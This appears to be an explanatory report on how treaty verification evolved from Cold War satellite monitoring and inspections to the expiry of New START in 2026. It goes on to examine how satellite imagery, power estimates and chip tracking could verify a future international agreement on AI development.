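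The shelters could not have affected the overall count much, because twelve silos were about 1 percent of the 1,054 American launchers and each soon came back into view. But they covered construction work on the silos, and the parties had agreed to limit silo dimensions, so a Soviet analyst had a fair reason to ask what was happening underneath.

Graybeal called this the only real and legitimate concern the Soviet side had raised. Buchheim noticed that Soviet officials liked to keep the number of complaints on each side about equal, which may explain some of their persistence.

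### Too vague to enforce?

The Heritage Foundation argued in 1978 that Moscow had deliberately left terms in the SALT texts undefined to suit weapons it was developing or about to test, and that it would exploit whatever the wording allowed. Paragraph 3 leaves plenty of room for this, because an accused party can claim that its purpose was innocent, that the cover did not impede verification, that no limit applied, or that it had always worked this way.

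Other critics stressed how much the Soviet Union was hiding. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper in the CIA's released files, alleges a "massive Soviet camouflage and concealment effort since 1972". In its findings on whether the United States could monitor SALT II, the Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its concealment and deception practices and perhaps add new ones. The committee nevertheless considered the Commission a valuable forum for resolving compliance questions.

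Graybeal defended the vague wording because he thought a precise definition would have encouraged Soviet engineers to design around it, while general language left the United States freer to challenge whatever it found suspicious. A detailed list of forbidden measures would also have revealed what American intelligence most needed to see. He was thinking partly of coded telemetry, which SALT II later covered in a separate rule. The same general language also allowed the Soviet Union to challenge the Minuteman shelters.

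Buchheim told the committee that in every case the United States had raised, either the questionable practice had stopped or new information had removed the concern. He also thought privacy helped, because Soviet officials would tolerate even the word "cheating" inside the Commission but reacted badly to public accusations.

The cases mostly support the defenders' claim that complaints changed behaviour. The net came down, the shelters shrank and then disappeared, and some of the Soviet practices of 1974 stopped. Buchheim's summary slightly overstates this last result, because the United States closed the matter when concealment stopped growing, without establishing that all three practices had ended.

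The critics were right that the clause was a poor tool for proving a violation. Neither government admitted a violation in any of these cases, and the Commission had no power to rule that one had occurred. A state that refused to change its behaviour could have defended itself almost indefinitely, as the United States did over the shelters for several years.

In the successful cases, the side that yielded also gave up fairly little. A net is easy to remove, and none of the cases tested whether a complaint could make a government uncover something it badly wanted to hide. The record includes only concealment that someone noticed, so it would leave out any forbidden weapon that either side hid successfully.

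After their experience with shelters, the two governments agreed in SALT II that neither would cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification by national technical means. The new rule left out the word "deliberate", so a party no longer had to prove why the other had built a shelter.

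## How later treaties added data, cooperation and inspectors

The shelter rule was a small part of SALT II, which President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Article XV of the treaty repeats the three paragraphs of 1972 almost word for word. But SALT II limited more than launchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, the United States wanted limits on the quality of weapons as well as equal numbers. Photographs alone were rarely enough to check limits on quality.

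### Declared numbers

SALT II limited each party to a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, which was to fall to 2,250 during 1981. Within that total, a party could have no more than 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and no more than 820 of those could be for ICBMs. Unlike the 1972 agreements, the treaty also included each government's declaration of how many weapons it had (the text is online as the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

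| Declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of which for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of which for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

By these figures, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 104 launchers or bombers to reach the first ceiling and another 150 to reach the second. The United States would have had to give up only 33 in all.

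In 1972 the Soviet ICBM total was an American estimate, so the Soviets could have dismissed any discrepancy as an American mistake. After 1979, if American analysts counted more silos in photographs than the Soviets had declared, they could point to a conflict with the Soviets' own figures.

### Counting rules and visible differences

SALT II addressed the old problem of how to verify a limit on MIRVs by classifying missiles by type. Once a party had flight-tested a missile with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere), every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs, even if some carried a single warhead. A similar rule applied to launchers. Analysts therefore had to observe the tests and recognise the type of silo, but did not need to know what each silo held.

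At two Soviet missile fields, near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the treaty counted every ICBM launcher as a launcher for MIRVs.

Flight tests also set the maximum number of warheads. A party could not test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more re-entry vehicles than it had tested on that type by 1 May 1979. The maximum was ten for the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18. A missile can perform the manoeuvres for releasing extra warheads without releasing any, so the treaty limited the manoeuvres too.

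These rules gave an upper limit on the re-entry vehicles each missile carried, not the actual number. The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven re-entry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three. It promised in the treaty to keep to three, but Soviet satellites could not check whether it did.

For bombers, the treaty relied on "functionally related observable differences", visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a mission. The Soviet Union agreed to give such features to 31 Myasishchev tankers, which were otherwise the same type of aircraft as one of its heavy bombers. The parties could also take cooperative measures to make differences between aircraft easier to see. New or converted launchers for missiles with MIRVs had to look different from other launchers. The treaty therefore sometimes required a government to change its equipment so that the other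 side could identify it, whereas the 1972 agreements had only required governments to avoid deliberate concealment.

SALT II also limited the increase in a silo's volume to 32 percent, down from the 52 percent that the 1972 understanding had arguably allowed. A 15 percent increase in diameter alone produces a 32 percent increase in volume (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32).

Satellites could not verify some other provisions. The Soviet Union promised not to produce the SS-16, an ICBM suited to mobile launchers, or the missile's third stage. A satellite might have detected a test or a deployed missile, but not a third stage inside a factory. A separate protocol banned the deployment of mobile ICBMs, but only until the end of 1981.

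### The dispute over encrypted telemetry

SALT II allowed each party to test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing types by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw weight, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. Photographs helped with length and diameter, but estimating weight to within 5 percent required data on how the missile performed in flight, and telemetry was the best source.

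Telemetry could reveal things about a missile that photographs of its exterior could not, as the SS-20 shows. Critics complained that Soviet engineers were encrypting the missile's test data. According to the Heritage Foundation, American analysts later decoded some of it and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. If fuel replaced the ballast, the missile could reach intercontinental range.

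An understanding attached to Article XV(3) of SALT II allowed each party to encrypt telemetry, except when "deliberate denial of telemetric information" impeded verification of the treaty.

This left open which measurements the other side needed and who decided. Data on fuel consumption would help an analyst estimate throw-weight, which the treaty limited, but verification did not require data on a warhead's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. An outsider who intercepts an encrypted signal, however, may not know which kind of data it contains. If the Americans named the measurements they were missing, they would also tell Soviet engineers which ones they could use, but if they refused, the Soviets could reply that they had hidden nothing relevant.

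President Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986, again citing encrypted telemetry as a violation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He also accused the Soviet Union of having too many missiles and bombers and of deploying a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25. The accusations about encryption and the SS-25 were connected, because whether the SS-25 counted as a new type could depend on a small difference in weight.

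The United States still reached a conclusion about the SS-25, but encryption would have impeded verification if it made the estimate much less certain. The American complaint was reasonable, although no neutral body ever judged it. The complaint also had limited legal force, because the Senate had never approved SALT II and both governments were observing the treaty voluntarily.

### The INF Treaty: inspectors and open roofs

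In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20. For the first time in these negotiations, the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at its missile sites.

Article XI let each side check the other's declared missiles at the start and watch their destruction. Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five.

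Inspectors also stayed permanently outside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah. Göttsche and Glaser (2021), in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, say this method, called perimeter monitoring, treats the factory like a "black box", with inspectors watching what enters and leaves but not seeing the work inside. The method suits missiles, which are large and easy to count. Göttsche and Glaser note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has been reluctant to use it, partly because the agency mostly checks nuclear materials, often in bulk.

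The Votkinsk plant mattered because it also assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. This resemblance also complicated satellite monitoring, because a shed at an SS-25 base could conceal an SS-20.

Article XII kept the bans on interference and concealment, and let each side make up to six requests a year to observe a base for road-mobile ICBMs. Within six hours of a request, the host had to open the roofs of all the launcher sheds at that base and move the missiles outside on their launchers. Everything had to stay in view until 12 hours after the request. This right lasted for three years at most.

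Because the observing side chose the time, a crew could not hide its launcher whenever a satellite was due. All the launchers at the base were also outside at once, so analysts could count them without counting any twice. Analysts could still miss launchers that were away on exercises.

### START I and New START

The two governments signed START I in July 1991 to reduce strategic weapons rather than only cap them. In the copy of the treaty hosted by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights group, Article I also commits the parties to further obligations in annexes, protocols and a memorandum. Three paragraphs on monitoring had been enough for the 1972 limits, but the parties now had to agree on what inspectors could measure and how to destroy missiles.

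The treaty also settled most of the argument about telemetry. Article X required each party to broadcast the measurements from its missile tests and give the other side recordings of them, and it banned encryption with limited exceptions. A government no longer had to prove that it needed a particular measurement. Article XI provided for inspections, and Article XII let each side ask the other to display mobile launchers and bombers in the open, where satellites could observe them.

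New START followed in 2010. It limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It required much less telemetry, for up to five launches a year. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty did not limit new types of missile, so the parties no longer needed as much data on how missiles performed.

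| Treaty | Non-interference clause | Main additions | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | Article XV | Declared numbers, counting rules, a telemetry rule | Never entered into force; the US abandoned it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Article XII | Inspections, factory monitoring, open roofs | The US withdrew in 2019 |
| START I (1991) | Article IX | Telemetry exchange, inspections, displays in the open | Expired in 2009 |
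| New START (2010) | Article X | Frequent notifications, identifiers on weapons, inspections | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

Under Article XI of New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage sites and test ranges. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and the host showed them its front section, with a cover over the re-entry vehicles. The inspectors counted the bumps under the cover and compared the count with the host's declaration. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check with a radiation detector.

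The parties also had to notify each other when they moved a weapon or changed its status. They exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to the researcher Matt Korda in NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). Nearly all of these came in the first 12 years, before the exchange broke down in 2023, an average of between five and six a day. *New START expires*, an Uzbek news report from buzb.uz, puts the number of inspections at more than 300. That is plausible, because the two sides together could make 36 a year and inspections continued for about nine years.

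### Why inspectors still needed satellites

Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, which satellites could not do, but they examined only a sample of missiles. If a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in 20 and inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random, they would have a 40 percent chance of finding an overloaded missile in the first year (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about a 79 percent chance over three years. These figures assume that the country could not remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrived.

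The inspectors could also visit only places covered by the treaty's procedures, so finding a secret missile base elsewhere in Russia would still have depended on satellites and other intelligence.

Under many of the new measures, each party told the other where to point its satellites. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled ICBM or submarine missile left Votkinsk, so the United States knew when to watch the factory and the destination. When a party eliminated a bomber, it had to cut up the fuselage and leave it in view for at least 60 days.

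Inspections also helped satellite analysts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that visits under New START helped the intelligence agencies understand Russian forces. An analyst who knows from a visit what a building is for can interpret later photographs of it more reliably. Göttsche and Glaser add that satellite photographs help inspectors plan their visits and check whether a government has declared everything.

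The end of inspections tested how well outside monitoring could work alone. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Even so, the State Department reported in January 2025 that it had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits.

That supports the view that national technical means can detect a large build-up without inspectors, but the test was favourable because American analysts could still draw on information from years of inspections and declarations. That information becomes less useful as forces change. The department's conclusion also covered only large-scale activity, so it does not show that satellites could have detected a few extra warheads.

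### What ended on 5 February 2026

In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for one more year, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that the idea sounded good (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). But the United States had not replied to the offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Arms Control Association, 2026).

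That day, Trump called New START badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and said that American experts should work on a new treaty. The accusation fits Russia's refusal to allow inspections better than it fits the number of weapons Russia had. *After New START* (2026), an article on Military.com, notes that American officials had reported that Russia was below the limits until the end. According to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, Moscow said it assumed that the treaty no longer applied and that both sides were free to choose their next steps.

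The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* cites an Axios report that negotiators in Abu Dhabi were working on a non-binding promise to keep the limits for at least six months. Nothing seems to have come of it. In August, the Moscow business daily Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the previous six months as a period without arms control and said that Washington had declined to discuss extending the limits.

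*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), a November article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that Putin, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such a general statement does not restore any of the treaty's obligations.

In *A New Era*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Wilson pointed out that the ban on interference expired along with the limits. The ban on deliberate concealment expired too. The United States now depends mainly on national technical means to assess Russian forces, but it has lost the main treaty clause that protected those means. Accepting Putin's offer might not have saved the clause, because the offer covered only the numerical limits.

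Some duties remain, but they are narrower or less specific:

- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, has its own non-interference clause in Article II. A companion treaty of 1976 on peaceful nuclear explosions has one in Article IV. Neither government is known to have ended either treaty, but the clauses protect only the monitoring of those explosions.
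- The US–Soviet agreement of September 1971 still requires notification of some signs of interference with missile-warning systems, but it does not directly ban interference.
- The Outer Space Treaty requires states to consult before activities in space that they expect to cause harmful interference with other states' peaceful activities there.
- The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, which would probably make it unlawful to destroy another country's satellite in peacetime. It is much less clear that the Charter prohibits briefly dazzling or jamming one.

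On the broad reading of non-interference, the United States could argue that the 1974 treaty still protects a satellite that photographs Russia's nuclear test site, even while it is photographing missile bases elsewhere. Russia could answer that the treaty does not protect the monitoring of missiles.

The Council on Foreign Relations warns of a more immediate danger, that intelligence analysts could now suspect an attack is under way if something blinds an early-warning satellite. The old clause gave each government a reason to expect the other to leave its satellites alone, though it could not have prevented an accident or stopped a determined attacker.

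### Inspections by satellite

Three months before New START expired, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed an interim agreement that would use satellites instead of on-site inspections. Morić is a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda works for the Federation of American Scientists. They call their approach "cooperative technical means" because each country would help the other observe it from outside.

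The two countries would first return to New START's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and reaffirm the ban on interference. They would then display weapons for each other's satellites. For missiles, the observing side would choose the launcher and a time window, as inspectors once chose which missile to examine.

| Weapon | What the host would display | How satellites would check it | What would remain uncertain |
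|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | The inside of the silo, with the door open | A very sharp photograph | Whether the object is a missile or a decoy |
| Submarine missile | The tubes, with the hatches open in port | A very sharp photograph | Whether an object in a tube is a missile or a cover |
| Mobile launcher | The launcher at its base, with a code or marking | Radar or photographs, depending on the marking | The total number, because launchers move |
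| Bomber | A code on the wings or fuselage | Radar to find the aircraft, photographs to read the code | Which weapons it carries |
| Deployed warheads | The re-entry vehicles, with the missile's nose cover off | A count from photographs | Whether each one is nuclear |

Radar satellites can observe at night and through cloud, which partly solves the weather problem that HEXAGON and GAMBIT had. Their images cannot show a painted code, so the proposal still needs ordinary photographs taken in clear weather. Software would compare successive radar images and alert analysts when an aircraft had moved.

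The evidence is strongest for counting silos. Digging one for a Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, which is hard to hide. In 2021 researchers outside government used satellite images to find hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading an SS-18 into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites that pass more often than every 12 hours have a good chance of seeing the work.

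It is harder to tell whether a silo contains a missile. Morić and Korda show a commercial photograph, with a resolution of 30 centimetres, of five bumps inside a submarine's open tubes, but they cannot tell whether these are missile canisters or protective seals. American government satellites have a resolution of 10 centimetres or better, as Trump revealed in 2019 by posting a secret image of an Iranian launch site. Morić and Korda think this would probably be sharp enough for silos in good conditions. A host could help by painting missile covers a distinctive colour or placing radar reflectors in empty silos.

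Counting warheads is the weakest part of the proposal. A satellite could count exposed re-entry vehicles but could not tell real ones from dummies, so the count would give only a maximum. The parties could instead assign a fixed number of warheads to each missile, as SALT II did for each missile type, and avoid looking under the nose cover. That would be simpler, but it would not detect missiles loaded above the assigned number.

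Morić and Korda suggest monitoring the roads to bunkers where warheads are stored. A country could lay metal chains or compacted sand across the road, which a truck would disturb. A radar satellite can detect such small changes in the ground between two passes, though satellites could still miss the movement of a few weapons. Morić and Korda would eventually bring inspectors back for an initial visit to establish that some sites contain no warheads.

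They present SALT II as a precedent but wrongly say it provided for short-notice inspections. The treaty text contains no such provision, so the precedent is closer to their proposal than they suggest. However, SALT II limited types of missile and maximum loadings, whereas New START limited the number of warheads actually deployed, which satellites would struggle to confirm.

Morić and Korda acknowledge that their system would at first be less likely to detect cheating than one with inspectors. They expect confidence to approach New START's level as observers learn each other's routines. That is plausible for launchers and bombers, but more photographs would not solve the problem of decoy warheads, because a good decoy looks the same in every photograph.

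Unlike the Cold War arrangement, the plan would let a government publish commercial images to support an accusation without revealing what its own satellites can do. It would also make refusing to open a silo a warning sign in itself. But it would require Russia to accept more verification than Putin offered in September 2025.

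## What can be seen of AI development from outside

The Interim Agreement limited missile silos, so a photograph of a new one was direct evidence. An AI model is a computer file, which no satellite can photograph. A state checking an AI agreement from outside would have to look for the equipment that companies use to make and run models.

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised processors, called AI chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers, or weights, until it performs well. Using the finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, also requires chips. Companies keep the chips in data centres, the largest of which can draw as much electricity as a city.

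### What an agreement might limit

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two kinds of violation. One is a data centre that is larger than the agreement allows or in a forbidden place. The other is a training run that exceeds an agreed limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Governments could also write rules about the models themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of requiring developers to test, before deploying a model widely, how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction.

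| Possible limit | Traces outside the building | What the traces leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Size or number of data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines, heat | Which chips are inside |
| Number of AI chips | Factory output, sales figures, customs records | Where the chips went after the sale |
| Training compute | Months of electricity use and heat | Whether the chips were training anything |
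| What a model can do | None until someone releases it | The abilities of unreleased models |
| How people use a model | Few, apart from the results | Who is using it, and for what |

The limits near the top of the table are easier to observe but further from what governments worry about. Training compute is a compromise. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it as a proxy for danger but call it highly imperfect.

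Wasil and colleagues use "national technical means" for anything a state can do without the other's permission, including studying customs records, following payments for chips and rewarding whistleblowers. The phrase had a narrower meaning in 1972, so a clause copied from the ABM Treaty would probably not protect all the methods they list.

### What a data centre looks like from above

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and AI chips produce so much of it in a small space that most modern AI data centres need large cooling equipment outside. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research organisation Epoch AI explains how it distinguishes these buildings from warehouses and factories. It looks for three things together:

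- cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building;
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along the walls;
- a substation, where power arrives from the grid.

Most of these features are visible in photographs with a resolution of 50 centimetres, although analysts need about 30 centimetres to count the smaller fans. By that measure, analysts could have recognised a large data centre in photographs from GAMBIT satellites in 1970.

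The outward signs of a data centre vary by country and company. Chinese builders often put substations indoors. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, but it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how much satellite images can establish. It compares what commercial and free images show at two sites with what companies and utilities had announced.

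One was a data centre that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each, or 100 MW in total. On 15 October 2024 it announced that it had broken ground. A free image from the day before, with a resolution of only ten metres, supported the announcement by showing the outline of the site and freshly disturbed earth.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and they were still working on them in images from late May and June. What looked like steel framing was nearing completion only around August. The study allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it said it would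 complete the initial phase in December 2026. The images fit the later date much better.

The other site was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) runs in Memphis, Tennessee. The study identified the main hall, three substations, gas turbines, backup generators and two kinds of cooling equipment. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation. Another was about the same size, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, and a later announcement from the utility confirmed this. The inference depended on the utility's published figure for the first substation.

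The clearest contradiction was in the number of turbines. According to the study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines that the authorities had approved by then.

This resembles the disputes over Soviet nets and American silo shelters, in which a visible object led to a complaint and then a change. But the photographs that exposed the extra turbines came from a hired aeroplane, and a foreign government could not lawfully fly one over Memphis. The study argues that a satellite could also have counted the turbines, which is reasonable because one did so in October.

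The photographs could not show how many chips were in either building, what kind they were or what they were doing. The study warns that a substation beside a data centre may supply something else, and that analysts may not recognise a data centre unless they already know where to look, as they did with both of its sites, which were public knowledge. It suggests that images of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, might show rows of equipment, which would help analysts estimate how many chips a hall could hold.

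### How analysts estimate power and chips

Epoch estimates a site's size mainly from its cooling equipment. It compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that features such as the number and diameter of the fans predict how much heat a unit can remove. The calculation is then:

IT power = number of units × capacity of each unit ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. The overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling also removes from lighting and power supplies. Epoch estimates the number of chips inside by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server. It usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

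Analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed almost exactly the same figure. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is impossible for a building of that size. Epoch thinks about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

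In August 2026 Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put xAI's second Memphis site at 946 MW, with chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of comparison. By November, a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, owned by Amazon and used by the AI developer Anthropic, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That ranking is uncertain because Epoch's margin of error is a factor of 1.4, which puts Colossus 2 anywhere between about 680 and 1,320 MW.

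Several kinds of evidence can narrow such a range. In June, Epoch AI compared three figures for Colossus 2: a company filing that implied at least 830 MW for the servers, cooling equipment for about 850 MW, and turbines that could support about 900 MW. Earlier, when people were claiming that the site had reached a gigawatt, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling. Images are good for detecting this kind of exaggeration because a site cannot run more chips than it can cool. A party to a treaty would be more likely to understate its capacity, and the problem would then be equipment that is hidden or missing from the images.

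### A worked example

Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times the size of the largest runs in 2024 by Wasil and colleagues' figure. A state secretly uses 10,000 H100-class chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

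10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

The speed applies to an H100 calculating with 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most leading developers now use for training. The run would then take about 146 days if the chips still achieved 40 percent of their maximum speed.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, on xAI's first Memphis site, estimates that 100,000 H100s needed 139 MW of IT power in September 2024, so 10,000 would need about 14 MW. Scher and Thiergart's figure of roughly 6 MW for 5,000 H100s implies about 12 MW for 10,000. On Epoch's usual assumptions, cooling and other overheads would bring the facility's total to between 17 and 20 MW.

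The secret site would need about 1.5 percent of the power of Colossus 2, and a data centre of that size is not distinctive. Scher and Thiergart cite one estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW, and another that more than 80 percent of data centre electricity was used for work other than AI.

The power needed for a given amount of computing also depends on the chips. The table divides Epoch's estimates of IT power by its estimates of computing capacity. Epoch often infers one from the other, so the results partly reflect its assumptions about each chip.

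| Site | Chips | IT power for the equivalent of 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 14 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon's own | 13 MW |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 8.5 MW |
| Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 21 MW |

The same run would need a site little more than half as large with the newest Nvidia chips in the table as with H100s. A Chinese developer using Huawei's chips would need about two and a half times as much power as one using Nvidia's latest, so its site would be easier to find. The difference may not shrink soon, because Epoch's projection for a Horinger building due in 2028 with newer Huawei chips implies about 36 MW for the same computing capacity.

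### Is there a large site?

Outside observation works well for the very largest data centers, because a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts covers a lot of ground and needs rows of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Finding every site is harder. In November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. It estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. Analysts using public sources therefore did not know where a large share of the world's AI chips were.

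Epoch usually learns of a site from news reports, company statements or permits, and only then looks at images. For example, a *New York Times* report that a group of Amazon data centres was in Madison County, Mississippi, led Epoch's analysts to search images of the county. They saw a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

A government with its own satellites can photograph whole countries repeatedly, so it should be better than other observers at finding data centres. But analysts have to recognise what is in the pictures, and American analysts took years to identify the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was larger and more unusual than a data centre. Wasil and colleagues point out that a government could hide a data centre by building it underground, disguising its cooling or putting it inside a power plant.

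There may also be little construction to notice. xAI, for example, put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux building. Epoch dates the first work there to 24 April 2024 and the first 100,000 chips to 2 September, a little over four months later. By comparison, Perry worried about weapons that a state could deploy in nine months or less.

Electricity records could reveal a site that photographs miss, but not if the site generates all its own power. Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres in the world, was taking no electricity from the local utility in mid-May 2026, according to the data firm Cleanview, so the utility's records for that period would not have revealed it. However, its turbines were visible in satellite images, from which Cleanview estimated that there were 59.

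Scher and Thiergart would focus more on tracking chips than buildings, because fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the chips. Outsiders can estimate how many chips exist. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI's total came from financial reports and analysts' estimates, since companies often do not publish exact sales. Ten thousand H100s are less than 0.07 percent of 15 million, so a state could divert that many without noticeably changing the estimate. Outsiders would need help from manufacturers or inspectors to track individual chips precisely enough to catch this.

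### Is it running?

Once analysts know where a large site is, they can often tell whether it is operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* does this for a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia using satellite images, and fills some gaps with company and local government announcements. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. Analysts saw such smears over one building in June 2025 and concluded that the building was operating.

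In March 2026 the analysts saw condensed water vapour above some of the first building's cooling towers. A second building also had cooling towers, but no vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof. The analysts judged that this building was not yet operating at full capacity. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August a third building was running, and Epoch estimated the campus at 170 MW.

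An observer who sees a few fans turning cannot tell from them how hard the chips are working or whether the racks are full. Epoch's figures are for capacity, and data centres typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. For Horinger, Epoch accounted for unfilled racks by multiplying the capacity by a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the area.

Heat may be a better sign. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal images to future research but notes that the company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 with a thermal resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which should be fine enough to compare neighbouring buildings. Its images could not distinguish the heat of training from that of other computing. Epoch also uses thermal cameras on drones, which a foreign government could not do.

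If an observer could measure a site's electricity use over several months, it could calculate an upper limit on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed there, as Wasil and colleagues propose. The limit would depend on the type of chip. With the electricity that H100s need to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips at Colossus 2 would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

### What is it computing?

Photographs of a data center show almost nothing about who is using it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which until then had mainly served xAI's own models. Epoch AI examined an image from 15 June and found no major changes since February except some solar panels beside the building, and nothing in the image showed that the site had a new user.

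Analysts are often unsure who is using a site even when they can estimate its power capacity. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of IT power, but lists the Chinese company ByteDance only as the possible owner and user of the chips there. The customers may also be in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, so their location does not reveal who uses them.

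A site's purpose is no easier to establish. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, and does not currently plan to use them for training. An image could confirm the building's existence and perhaps its power supply, but the same chips can often do both training and inference, and their owner could change the plan without altering the building.

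This matters most for a limit on training compute. At the speed and utilisation in the worked example, a single run using all the chips at Colossus 2 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days. Even if a satellite photographed the site every morning, the images could look like those of an ordinary data centre at work.

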